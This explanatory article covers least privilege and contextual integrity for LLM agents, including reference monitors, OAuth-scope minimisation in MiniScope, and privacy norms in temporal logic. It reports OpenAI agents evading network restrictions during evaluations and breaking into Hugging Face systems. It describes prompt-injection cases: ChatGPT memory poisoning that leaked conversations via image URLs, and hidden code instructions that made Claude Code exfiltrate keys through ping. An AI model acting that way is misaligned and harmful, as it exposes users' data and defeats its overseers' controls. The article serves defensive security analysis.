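# Least privilege and contextual integrity for LLM agents, and why generated policies cannot guarantee them

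## Agents, permissions and policies

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that carries out a user's task by calling tools in a loop. The model only takes in and produces text. The tools are ordinary software functions that search the web, run commands, read a mailbox or send a message. Two principles that predate such agents bear on what an agent should be allowed to do. Least privilege means that a component should have only the permissions its task needs. Contextual integrity means that information should flow only as the norms of its social setting allow. What these principles require depends on the task, which the user describes in a sentence of ordinary language. Many systems therefore have a language model write the rules for each task and a conventional program enforce them.

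### How an agent works

Suppose a user named Alice asks an agent to "Get unread emails related to work and respond to any that are urgent", a task from *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025). The agent can read, send, forward and delete her email.

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes the loop that an agent then runs. The agent keeps a running text, called the context, which begins with a system prompt (the developer's instructions, including the list of available tools) and Alice's request. At each step the agent sends the whole context to the model, which outputs either a final answer or a tool call. A tool call is a request to run a named function with given arguments, such as a send function with a recipient, a subject and a body. The software around the model runs the function, appends the result to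 the context and sends the longer text back to the model. For Alice, the first call might list the unread messages, the next few might fetch their contents, and later ones might send replies. The sequence of calls and results is the agent's trajectory. Nobody specifies it in advance, and a different inbox would have produced a different one.

The list of tools in this loop does not depend on the task. The developer connects the tools before any request arrives, so the list has to cover whatever users may ask for, and the agent can still call the delete function while it answers urgent mail. According to Kim and colleagues, an agent by default has full access to all its tools and data and can call any tool at any time.

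### Two causes of unwanted actions

A message in Alice's inbox might contain an instruction to forward her mail to an outside address. If the model then outputs a call that forwards the mail, the attacker has used Alice's permissions without having any of their own. This attack is called prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content the agent reads in order to change what it does. It works because the model receives Alice's request and the stranger's email as a single text, any part of which can influence the output. Conventional computers address a similar problem with hardware support. The operating system can mark regions of memory as data, and the processor will then refuse to run their contents as code. Kim and colleagues point out that language models have no such separation between data and instructions.

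The agent also cannot ignore every instruction it finds in an email, because Alice asked it to respond to urgent messages, and these often ask for something. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that users often want an agent to adjust its task to what it finds along the way. They distinguish a harmful injection from a useful adjustment by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

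An attack on ChatGPT's macOS app shows how injection and excess permission combine. It is one of eleven real attacks analysed in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and five other institutions. A malicious document or website planted instructions in the app's "Memories" feature, which stores facts about the user between conversations. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the text. This was possible because the app could reach any server at any time, even though none of the user's requests required contact with the attacker's.

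An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. The model may misjudge which messages are urgent, confuse two recipients with similar names, or delete a message it should have archived. It may also pursue a legitimate goal by means that nobody authorised. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes such a case at OpenAI, where agents in internal training and evaluation runs got around their network restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some model-level safeguards had been switched off. The agents were pursuing their evaluation tasks, with no outside attacker directing them.

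The cause matters less than one might expect when granting permissions. Alice loses her mail whether a planted instruction or a misreading led to the delete call, and a rule that blocks the call helps in both cases.

### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

One response is to train the model to behave better. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* grants that defences inside the model can substantially reduce the number of successful attacks, and that controls outside it take engineering effort and sometimes reduce usefulness. But persistent attackers have kept finding ways past the model-level defences. The paper proposes treating the model the way an operating system treats an untrusted program, and putting the controls outside the model.

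The classical form of this arrangement dates from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even though some of them might be hostile and able to write their own programs. The report's central idea was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a user or program to reach a file, a device or another program against a list of authorised kinds of access. The list is like a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might reach, and the permitted operations (read, write, execute) in the cells.

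Anderson required the checking mechanism to be tamper-proof, invoked on every access, and small enough to analyse and test completely. Without complete analysis and testing, there would be no basis for certifying that it works. These conditions were demanding at the time. GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer, confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but mostly suspended that check while the operating system was acting on the program's behalf. The whole operating system could not serve as the checking mechanism either, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

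In an agent, the model is the untrusted program. The security boundary lies between the model and the files, accounts and people its tool calls could affect. The reference monitor is a program at that boundary that checks every tool call against the policy before the call runs. The policy is a set of rules, which a program can check, about which calls may run. If Alice's policy doesn't permit forwarding mail, the monitor rejects the forward call, however persuasive the planted email was. The model can read the rejection and try something else.

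The trusted computing base consists of the parts that must work correctly for security to hold. NIST, the US standards institute, formally defines it in its glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* as all the protection mechanisms in a computer system, across hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. For an agent, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes in the trusted computing base the host operating system, the sandbox that isolates the agent, the reference monitor and the policy, but not the model.

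The monitor is deterministic by design, meaning it always gives the same answer to the same call under the same policy. A developer could instead have a second language model judge each call, and it might judge well most of the time, but that is not enough against an attacker. Christodorescu and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a monitor that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time. That rate would be respectable against random faults, but an attacker can search for inputs in the remaining 1% and reuse them.

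Anderson's requirement that every access be checked is also harder to meet than it sounds. In the OpenAI case, the restrictions covered the agents' direct network connections but not a shared service for fetching software packages. The agents reached the internet by having that service connect for them.

Even a perfect monitor can only enforce the rules it has. If Alice's policy permits sending mail to anyone, the monitor will allow a reply to a stranger just as it allows a reply to her manager. The rules must also refer to things a program can inspect, such as the name of the function or the domain of the recipient's address. A program can't directly inspect whether a message is urgent, though a rule might use some stand-in for urgency.

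### Why one fixed policy does not fit an agent

On a phone, the app's developer is in a good position to write the policy. According to Android Developers' *Permissions on Android*, a developer who decides that an app needs to access restricted data or perform restricted actions declares the corresponding permissions. For example, an app that needs the camera has a line for it in its manifest, a file that accompanies the app. The system grants some permissions automatically at installation, and the app has to request others while it runs. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that this works tolerably well because an app is generally built for a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can know in advance what it needs. An outsider can also analyse the code to see why the app requests a permission and whether its stated function requires it.

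An agent, by contrast, gets its purpose from a user's request after installation. It also has no fixed program to analyse, because the model in effect composes a new one for each request. The same researchers give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to post a comment saying that the job is done on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but it needs nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything in GitLab.

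Alice's mailbox shows the difficulty more fully. Here is what she might ask for in one week, with the calls each request needs.

| Request | Read | Send | Forward | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to urgent work email | yes | yes | no | no |
| Clear out last year's newsletters | yes | no | no | yes |
| Pass this month's invoices to the accountant | yes | no | yes | no |

Let N(t) be the set of calls that task t needs, assuming for now that this set is well defined, and let P be the set of calls that a fixed policy allows. Over-permission means that P allows calls outside N(t), and under-permission means that P leaves out calls in N(t), so the monitor refuses calls the task needs. To avoid under-permission on every task, P must contain the union of all the N(t), which for Alice is all four kinds of call. To avoid over-permission on every task, P must lie inside their intersection,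 which is reading alone, and the agent can't complete any of the three tasks just by reading. A single P can avoid both faults on every task only if all tasks need exactly the same calls. Finer rules don't remove the problem, since the right recipients also change from one request to the next.

Tsai and Bagdasarian measured both sides of this dilemma. They built an agent that could handle files and email on a Linux machine, wrote twenty tasks for it, and ran each task five times under different policies. On average, the agent completed 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.2 under a fixed permissive policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none under a fixed restrictive policy that blocked every action that changes something. They also placed an email in the mailbox with a request to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to a particular address. Forwarding them might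 be proper if the user had asked the agent to deal with urgent requests. The agent without a policy forwarded the messages even when the user had only asked it to sort email into categories, and the permissive policy did not prevent such forwarding.

The zero completion rate was inevitable because all twenty tasks required some change to files or mail. The tasks were also synthetic, and the model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has long since superseded, so the completion figures are weak evidence about current agents. The two failures of the fixed policies depend less on the model. A better model still cannot write a file if the monitor blocks all writes, and a policy that allows forwarding allows it for every task.

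Hand-written exceptions can ease the dilemma, but someone has to foresee each one. Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, required human approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but it let the network-testing command `ping` run without approval. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys from the developer's machine and ping an address that contained them. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker. Programmers have good reason to use `ping` when testing a connection, but hardly any task needs it with arbitrary arguments.

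Another option is to ask the user before every risky call. Tsai and Bagdasarian note that frequent confirmations tire users and lead them to grant too much, which brings back over-permission. They also concede that some agents are narrow enough to resemble ordinary applications, and that existing access control methods may be enough for those. The dilemma is sharpest for general assistants, which also have access to a person's whole mailbox.

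The remaining option is to let the policy change with the task. For Alice's request it would permit reading and sending, perhaps only to colleagues, and refuse forwarding and deletion; for the newsletters it would permit deletion and refuse sending. Security experts cannot write such rules for every user, so developers have turned to a policy generator, a language model that writes a policy from the user's task. The monitor can remain a small deterministic program, but the policy is also part of the trusted computing base, and the model that writes it has no contract. A contract would state precisely what the model guarantees, so that its output could be checked against that statement. The monitor will enforce the generated policy exactly as written, even if the policy is wrong.

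## What least privilege requires of an agent

The usual statement of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which lists it among eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. The principle is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit after a privilege is misused, because fewer programs held it. They gave the military rule of "need to know" as an example.

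Saltzer had published almost the same sentence a year earlier, in an article about the Multics operating system. The 1974 version, which Seamons (2017) quotes in lecture slides, said the least "amount" of privilege instead of the least "set". The change probably mattered little at the time, but it matters when someone tries to compute the least privilege. One of two unequal amounts is always smaller, but two sets can each contain something the other lacks, in which case neither is the lesser.

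Even conventional software falls far short of least privilege. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis of cloud accounts in which identities (the users and programs with access) used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs attached to code repositories) had more privilege than they needed, even though a workflow's job is written down in advance.

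### Over-permission and under-permission for one task

For a single task, least privilege requires that P, the set of calls the policy permits, equal N, the set of calls the task needs. Over-permission is P∖N (calls permitted but not needed), and under-permission is N∖P (calls needed but not permitted).

For the comment on GitLab issue 745, N contains only opening that issue and writing in its comment box. A policy that lets the agent open and comment on every issue has no under-permission, but its over-permission includes commenting on issue 746. A policy that only lets the agent open issue 745 has no over-permission, but the task fails because the agent can't comment. A policy can also have both faults, such as one that lets the agent open every issue and comment on none. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that frontier models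 made both errors on the AuthBench benchmark, withholding access that a task needed while granting access that it didn't.

Saltzer and Schroeder observed that people quickly notice when a mechanism wrongly refuses access, but may not notice in normal use when it wrongly allows access. A benchmark that only checks whether an agent completes its tasks will therefore miss excess permissions. Counting successful attacks isn't enough either, because it covers only the attacks that somebody tried.

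*Ajar* (2026) measures both faults directly at each "decision point", meaning the start of the task or the state after some of the task's own calls have run. Sufficiency is the share of required calls that a defence allows, or |N∩P| / |N|. Over-privilege leakage is the share of excess calls that the defence allows, weighted by harm. If X is the set of excess calls under test and w(c) is the harm of call c, leakage is the sum of w(c) over X∩P divided by the sum over X. In its tests, neither the success rate on ordinary tasks nor the success rate of attacks predicted leakage.

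### Why the needed set is hard to fix

These definitions assume that N is a definite set, but even the example of a short comment on one issue shows four ways in which it isn't.

An agent can often do one task by several plans. It could post the comment by typing in the box on the issue's web page, or by sending a request to GitLab's API. The first plan needs two browser permissions, and the second needs one permission to create a comment. Either set is enough, and the two share no permissions, so granting both gives the agent more than either plan needs. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) treats it as a general feature of agents that there are several minimal sets of permissions and no canonical rule for choosing among them. It recommends that deployments show the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

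The choice of tool shouldn't be left to the agent alone. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave 11 models tasks with six tools each, three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege. Two other models judged whether the tools could do the task, so that a preference for higher-privilege tools wouldn't just reflect the inability of the others to do it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* reports that across 544 such scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases.

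What a task needs can also depend on data that the agent reads only later. Suppose the user follows up with "summarize issue 745 for me". Christodorescu and colleagues imagine that the agent opens the issue, finds that it depends on another one, and decides to summarise both. Nobody could have predicted this from the request. A policy written beforehand must either let the agent read every issue, which is more access than most runs need, or confine it to issue 745, which would stop it from reading the second issue here. A policy that changes during the run could wait until the agent has read issue 745, but then text that strangers can write could influence the permissions.

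The answer changes again with how finely the system cuts its permissions. *Ajar* gives the example of a banking agent that reads a landlord's notice and updates the standing order for the rent. The task needs the same tool that an attacker would want, only with different arguments. If permissions name tools and nothing else, a policy that allows this tool has no over-permission at all. If permissions also name the payee and the amount, the same policy over-permits every other payee and every other amount. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which someone has to define least privilege:

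- which tools the agent can see;
- whether the current step requires the tool it selected;
- which arguments it may pass, such as a recipient, a path or an amount;
- how much of the output returns to the model;
- how much authority a sub-agent receives.

*Design Principles* (2002), a textbook chapter, says that a program that only adds to a file should have the right to append but not the right to write, which would let it alter what is already there. Commenting on an issue is likewise a form of appending. But the chapter concedes that most systems lack permissions fine enough to apply the principle precisely. If GitLab offered only a general right to write, the smallest workable P would include permission to edit the issue itself.

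An agent's need for a permission also ends when the step that required it ends. *Design Principles* requires a program to give up any extra right immediately after the action that needed it. Its example is a mail server, which should lose access to a message file as soon as it has written the file for delivery. Likewise, an agent that has posted its comment no longer needs write access. For the follow-up request, Christodorescu and colleagues consider wiping the agent's context and predicting a new policy from scratch. They regard this as secure, but the agent loses what it has learned. They see safely adjusting the old policy while the context contains untrusted text as an open question. If the system keeps the old permissions instead, the agent can still post comments while it reads a thread that other people wrote.

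So N depends on at least the task, the history of the run and the available units of permission. Even when all of these are fixed, N can have more than one minimal value.

### Computing a minimum from OAuth scopes

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) makes the answer computable by fixing some of these things in advance. It treats the agent's own plan as the statement of what the task needs, and it takes its units of permission from the services the agent connects to.

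Those units are OAuth scopes. OAuth is the standard behind the screens where users decide whether an application may access their Google or Slack account. If the user agrees, the service gives the application an access token, so the application never receives the password. Each token carries one or more scopes, and each scope allows a particular set of API methods, the functions a service offers to other programs.

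MiniScope first collects from each service's public documentation which methods each scope allows. This step uses no user data, so an attacker who plants text in someone's mailbox can't influence it. MiniScope then arranges the scopes in a hierarchy. One scope is broader than another if it includes all of the other's methods and at least one more. A scope's parent is the broader scope with the fewest methods. The hierarchy is based on the assumption that a scope with more methods is more sensitive.

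For Google Calendar, this gives a single tree of height 5, built from 17 scopes over 37 methods. The scopes' names are a poor guide to their place in the tree. The scope `events.readonly` sounds broader than `events.public.readonly` but accepts fewer methods. The hierarchy also has a weakness, because it ranks scopes by what they let an agent do and ignores whose data they cover. Two scopes that accept exactly the same methods can share a node, even if one covers public events and the other covers events the user owns.

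Given a plan, one might pick the narrowest scope for each call and combine the results. That would work if the scopes accepting a method always lay on a single path through the tree. But 24 of the 37 Calendar methods can be reached by more than one path, and the combination may then be larger than necessary. Zhu and colleagues therefore state the problem as an integer linear program, which means minimising a weighted sum of whole-number variables under linear constraints. Let V be the set of scopes. The variable x_v is 1 if the solver selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't. For each call e_i in the plan, S_i is the set of scopes that accept it. The program is:

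minimise Σ cost(v) · x_v, over all v in V

subject to, for every S_i: Σ x_v ≥ 1, over all v for which subtree(v) ∩ S_i is not empty

Here subtree(v) is v and everything below it in the hierarchy, and cost(v) is the number of methods v allows. Each constraint ensures that at least one selected scope covers the call. The solver handles each application separately.

### A worked example

Suppose an issue tracker has ten methods and four scopes. The scopes are invented because Zhu and colleagues did not study GitLab.

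| Scope | Methods it allows | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | open an issue, list issues, search issues | 3 |
| B | list, post, edit and delete comments | 4 |
| C | open an issue, post a comment, add a reaction, subscribe, mark as read | 5 |
| D | all ten methods | 10 |

Scope D is the parent of the other three. The plan for "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" has two calls, opening an issue and posting a comment. Scopes A, C and D accept the first, and B, C and D accept the second. The program becomes:

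minimise 3x_A + 4x_B + 5x_C + 10x_D

subject to x_A + x_C + x_D ≥ 1 and x_B + x_C + x_D ≥ 1

Scopes A and B together have a score of 7, C alone has 5, and D alone has 10. The solver returns C because its score is lowest. Picking the narrowest scope for each call would have returned A and B. Even C allows five methods, though the plan needs only two.

This result depends heavily on the cost function. A and B together let the agent delete comments but not add reactions, and C does the reverse, so neither set of permissions contains the other. The solver chooses C only because it counts methods. If C let the agent close the issue instead of subscribing to it, C would still have a cost of 5 and the solver would still choose it. But if an operator weighted closing an issue as heavily as four ordinary methods, C's cost would be 8 and the solver would switch to A and B. Zhu and colleagues note that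 developers can substitute another cost function, and they leave the choice of a good one to separate research.

Next, the user asks for a summary of the issue, so the new plan opens the issue and lists its comments. Only B and D allow the second call, so the agent must hold one of them. If the solver ignores earlier grants, the optimum is A and B, with an objective value of 7. The agent can then post, edit and delete comments, although the task only requires reading. The result would be worse if the user had granted C for the whole session. MiniScope keeps earlier grants by fixing their variables at 1, so the solver would start with x_C = 1 and add B. The agent would then hold eight methods for a task that needs two.

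The user decides how long a grant lasts. When the solver finds that a plan needs new scopes, MiniScope shows them with short descriptions and lets the user allow them always, once, or for this session, or refuse them. The agent receives a session token and never holds the user's credentials. A checker intercepts each call, compares it with the scopes granted for that session, and attaches the real credentials only if those scopes cover the call.

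This last part gives MiniScope a precise guarantee. In its formal security game, an adversary chooses the language model and plants data in the connected services, and the system is secure if every call it executes lies within the permissions granted at that step. The guarantee therefore holds even if the model misbehaves, but it doesn't cover whether the granted permissions suit the task.

### How models did on the same problem

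Zhu and colleagues compared the solver with language models on synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack, Dropbox and Notion. Each application has between 32 and 247 methods. Requests needed one method, several methods of one application, or methods from more than one application. The model didn't have to work out what the user wanted, because it received the finished plan for each request. It also received the full list of which scopes accept which methods, and was told to return the minimum set of scopes. An answer counted as a miss if its scopes were insufficient for the plan or exceeded the solver's minimum.

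The three proprietary models (GPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) found the minimum in 70–83% of cases, and the two open models (Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-70B) in 20–34%. All five did worst on services with deep hierarchies and on plans that crossed applications. Even GPT 5 missed the minimum on about a third of the plans in one set of cross-application requests and about four fifths in the other.

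These figures make the proprietary models look worse than they were, because most of their misses were sets of scopes that worked but allowed somewhat too much. On average, GPT 5's answers allowed between 1.03 and 1.12 times as many methods as the solver's, depending on the type of request, while Qwen 3's allowed up to 2.19 times as many. With an average minimum of around 30 methods, GPT 5's worst average comes to three or four extra methods, though the count doesn't show whether any of them deletes things.

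All five models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better, but there seems to be little reason to use a model for this step. Once there is a plan and a table of scopes, finding the minimum is an ordinary calculation, and the solver is exact by construction. In the cross-application runs, the solver raised the average time per request from 4.9 to 5.2 seconds. With GPT 5 choosing the scopes, the average was 20.5 seconds, and each request cost about $0.063 more.

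The researchers also used the solver to check permissions that companies already request. They examined nine connectors, the ready-made links between ChatGPT or Claude and services such as Gmail, and compared the scopes each one requested at setup with the smallest set that would support its listed tools. Six connectors requested more scopes than they needed.

| Connector | Methods allowed by the requested scopes | Methods allowed by the minimum |
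|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google file storage | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

In late 2025, ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors requested scopes that allow changing and deleting mail and events, although the interface advertised only reading. Claude's connector for Google's file storage had an optional scope that also allowed changes and deletions, although it too was advertised as only reading. The companies may have changed these scopes since. The comparison treats everything a connector can do as needed, but any one request would use only a small part of it, so over-permission relative to a single task must be at least as large.

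### What MiniScope's minimum leaves out

MiniScope's solver finds the minimum scopes for a plan that comes from the untrusted agent. It keeps P as close to N_plan, the calls in the plan, as the scopes allow, but it doesn't limit how far N_plan exceeds N, the calls the task needs. If a planted instruction leads the agent to add a deletion to its plan, the solver will compute the smallest set of scopes that covers the plan, including the deletion.

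At that point, protection depends on the user. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks the agent to answer the latest email about an event, and the email contains an instruction to delete it after replying. The agent revises its plan to include sending and deleting, and MiniScope asks the user for full access to Gmail. The user refuses and the task stops. This works only if the user notices that a reply shouldn't need the right to delete, and refusing also stops the reply from being sent.

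The evaluation involved no real users, so how often people would face such questions is uncertain. The researchers had a language model write three months of plausible Gmail requests, around 500 in all, and simulated four kinds of user. One always granted permanent permission, one always granted permission once, one granted permanent permission only for reading, and one was a language model prompted to think about security. Depending on the user, the reported confirmation rates ranged from 18% to 60% of requests. The user who always granted permanent permission had to confirm only the first few requests, so the range seems to describe the more careful users. Asking per method required about four times as many confirmations from the simulated security-minded user as asking per scope. But even with per-scope prompts, a person who has to answer one on every second or every fifth request may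 stop reading them, and the researchers accept that users may approve requests that are too broad.

Misuse within a granted scope triggers no permission prompt. An agent with permission to send Slack messages can usually write to anyone in the workspace, so an attack that only changes the recipient needs no new scope. Zhu and colleagues exclude such attacks from MiniScope's guarantee. They suggest that a later version could read the recipient from the plan and restrict the permission to that person or channel. They chose the coarser design because approving every recipient separately would tire users further.

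### Over-privilege in skills and in real attacks

MiniScope never tests whether a planned call was necessary. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to do that for agent skills. A skill is a reusable package that adds an ability to an agent through a description, plain-language instructions and sometimes code. One real skill in the study tracks periods of concentrated work and graphs them. Its instructions also made the agent send the report to an outside Telegram account and collect information about the user's machine, neither of which a user had requested by asking for last week's graph.

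Their definition has two parts. For a privileged action a, such as reading sensitive data or running a command, and a user's request p:

OverPriv(a, p) holds if Auth(a, p) is false or Unnec(a, p) is true

Auth(a, p) means the request authorizes the action, including its data source, destination and side effects. Unnec(a, p) means the task still succeeds without the action. To test this, SkillScope generates requests the skill could serve, runs the skill with and without the suspicious action, and checks whether the modified run still does the essential steps and meets the user's goal.

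This lets an experiment test N, at least one action at a time. The authority condition adds a requirement that N lacks, because an action can be necessary for a task and still go beyond what the user authorised. However, removing single actions runs into the problem of several plans again. If a skill fetches the same file by two routes, the task still succeeds when either is removed, so the test would classify both as unnecessary although the task needs one of them.

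Wu and colleagues collected 110,046 skills from public marketplaces and kept 68,312 after removing duplicates and unavailable ones. SkillScope found suspicious actions in 8,328 of these and confirmed over-privilege in 6,590, or 9.6% of the 68,312. On a hand-labelled sample of 200 skills, it reached an F1 score of 94.53%, which combines the share of its alarms that were right with the share of real cases it caught. Half of that sample was over-privileged, a far larger share than in the marketplaces, so the score is weaker evidence for the 9.6% figure than it might seem. If SkillScope wrongly flagged only 3% of harmless skills, about 1,900 of the 6,590 would be false alarms. Wu and colleagues also rewrote skills so that over-privileged actions ran only when the task called for them. This cut such actions by 88.56%, and every legitimate task in that test still succeeded.

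Models also add excess privilege when they choose among skills. *FORTIS* (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In one test, they picked a skill from short descriptions. In another, they were given a skill with its documentation and every tool in the domain. Neither test told them which skills or tools carried more privilege, and the first didn't tell them to prefer skills with less. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* summarises the result as substantial over-privilege.

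Attacks on deployed agents give some idea of how much of the problem least privilege covers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classifies eleven real attacks by the security principles they violated. Its summary table marks six as failures of least privilege, and the text also attributes a seventh, the attack on ChatGPT's memory feature, to excess permission. The table marks three attacks as failures to check every access, two as failures to protect the trusted computing base from tampering, and two as cases where the design relied too much on a human. It marks all eleven as failures to control where information went, including those not attributed to excess permission. The researchers chose these attacks as illustrations, so six or seven out of eleven is not an estimate of how common failures of least privilege are.

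## What contextual integrity requires of an agent

Least privilege limits which calls an agent can make, but a permitted call can still carry the wrong information. Suppose Alice has two unread work emails. In one, her manager asks when a report will be ready. In the other, her colleague Bob, who is writing part of the report, says he will be away for two weeks because of an operation and asks her not to mention the operation to anyone. To answer the manager, Alice's agent has to read both emails and send a reply. If the reply explains the delay by describing Bob's operation, the agent has used only permissions it needed, but Bob has good reason to object. Contextual integrity is a theory of what makes such a disclosure wrong.

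### The norms of a setting

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) introduced the theory to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public, for example by closed-circuit television. According to the lecture slides *Privacy in Context* (Radics, 2009), US law protected people against intrusive government agents, restricted access to sensitive information, and kept intruders out of private spaces. None of these protections covers a shop's camera on a public street, because it involves no government agent, sensitive record or private space.

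Nissenbaum's alternative builds on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of separate "spheres of justice". People share information within social contexts such as healthcare, education or work, and each context has its own norms about what may go to whom. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of a physician who may share a patient's symptoms and family history with other doctors to help with a diagnosis, but not the patient's name. In a later book, which the research network Internet2 excerpts, Nissenbaum argues that people mostly care that information flows appropriately. She denies that the right to privacy is a right to control personal information or to restrict access to it.

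The 2004 article had separate norms for what information is appropriate in a context and for how it may travel. The theory now usually has a single form of norm with five parameters, which Datta (2018), in the slides *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, quotes from Nissenbaum:

- the sender, in a particular role;
- the recipient, in a particular role;
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about;
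- the type of information;
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information passes from sender to recipient.

The transmission principle is the least familiar of these. *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, by Datta, Blocki and colleagues, lists several examples. Confidentiality forbids the recipient from passing the information on. Consent requires the subject to agree beforehand, and notice requires somebody to tell the subject about the transfer. Reciprocity requires information to flow both ways, as it does between friends.

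Here are two replies that Alice's agent might send to her manager.

| Parameter | "The report will be a week late" | "Bob is having an operation" |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Alice, as an employee, through her agent | Alice, as an employee, through her agent |
| Recipient | her manager | her manager |
| Subject | Alice | Bob |
| Type of information | progress of her work | health |
| Transmission principle | a manager's question about work | Bob's request for confidentiality |

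The reply about the report is appropriate in an ordinary workplace, but the one about the operation isn't. Both have the same sender and recipient, so a rule about addresses can't distinguish them. The type of information doesn't settle the matter either, because the same sentence about Bob's operation would have been fine if he had asked Alice to tell the manager. For this reason, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, insist that an analysis that omits any of the five parameters is inconclusive.

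### When breaking a norm is justified

A flow that departs from an established norm is suspect because the norm serves a function. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) explains that a context's norms support its purpose by balancing the goals of the people in it. In healthcare, the purpose is a healthy population, and the people include doctors, patients and insurers. A new flow may upset that balance even if it breaks no law.

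This starting point opens the theory to the charge of conservatism. If established practice decides what is appropriate, then any new technology that changes the practice looks like a violation, and bad old norms look acceptable. As Radics summarises it, the theory responds by comparing how the existing norm and the proposed one affect values such as preventing harm, autonomy, equality of information, personal relationships and democracy. Departing from the existing norm counts against a flow, but the comparison can still favour it.

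Suppose a company gives each manager an agent that reads the whole team's mail and writes a weekly summary. Managers previously learned only what their staff chose to report, so the summary departs from the established norm. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu describe an assessment on three levels. The first is individual interests: managers save time, while people like Bob risk having their confidences passed upwards. The second is the effect on social values such as justice, fairness and the rule of law. The third is the effect on the purposes of the context itself. If staff stopped writing candidly to each other, the work might suffer, and the summaries would then defeat the purpose meant to justify them. The company might find it easier to defend a version that reads only project mailing lists.

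Such an assessment suits a decision about a whole practice. Nobody could carry it out for every email, so a policy for a single task more or less has to take the current norms as given.

### Norms in temporal logic

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2006) expresses part of the theory in logic. Its model describes a history of messages between parties who hold roles and whose knowledge grows as messages arrive. A norm is a formula that is true or false of such a history. The formulas use temporal logic, which adds operators for the past and the future, because many privacy rules depend on what happened before a transfer or require something to happen after it.

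One example comes from the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a US law on financial privacy. A financial institution may not disclose a consumer's personal information to a third party unless it has given the consumer a notice or does so later. Zimmer (2007), in *Economist on Contextual Integrity*, reproduces a plain-language version of the formula from *The Economist*. With the roles and the type of information as separate conditions, it becomes, for all parties p₁, p₂ and q, messages m and types of information t:

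G [ send(p₁, p₂, m) ∧ contains(m, q, t) ∧ inrole(p₁, institution) ∧ inrole(p₂, third-party) ∧ inrole(q, consumer) ∧ t ∈ personal-information → P send(p₁, q, notice) ∨ F send(p₁, q, notice) ]

G means "at all times", P means "at some earlier time" and F means "now or at some later time". The formula means that whenever an institution sends a third party a message containing personal information about a consumer, the institution has already sent that consumer a notice or will send one. It includes all five parameters: the sender p₁, the recipient p₂, the subject q, the type t and the transmission principle, which is the part after the arrow.

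This is a negative norm, meaning one that allows a transfer only if a condition holds. A positive norm states that a transfer may happen if a condition holds. Datta and colleagues give an example of each from HIPAA, the US health privacy law. A hospital may disclose health information for treatment, which is a positive norm. It must get the patient's authorisation before it discloses psychotherapy notes, with some exceptions, which is a negative norm. If φ₁⁺ to φₙ⁺ are the positive norms that apply to a transfer, and φ₁⁻ to φₘ⁻ are the negative ones, the transfer is acceptable when this formula is true:

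(φ₁⁺ ∨ … ∨ φₙ⁺) ∧ (φ₁⁻ ∧ … ∧ φₘ⁻)

So a transfer must satisfy at least one positive norm and every negative norm. If it satisfies no positive norm, the first bracket is false and the transfer is unacceptable. A policy that denies every call it doesn't list works the same way.

Alice's office might have a positive norm that employees may tell their manager about anything that affects a deadline, and a negative norm that they may pass on a colleague's health information only if the colleague has agreed. The new date for the report satisfies the positive norm, and the negative one doesn't apply to it. Bob's operation also satisfies the positive norm, because it affects the deadline, but it fails the negative one. Every item in a message must pass the check separately, so a reply that contains both the date and the operation fails, even though the date alone would pass.

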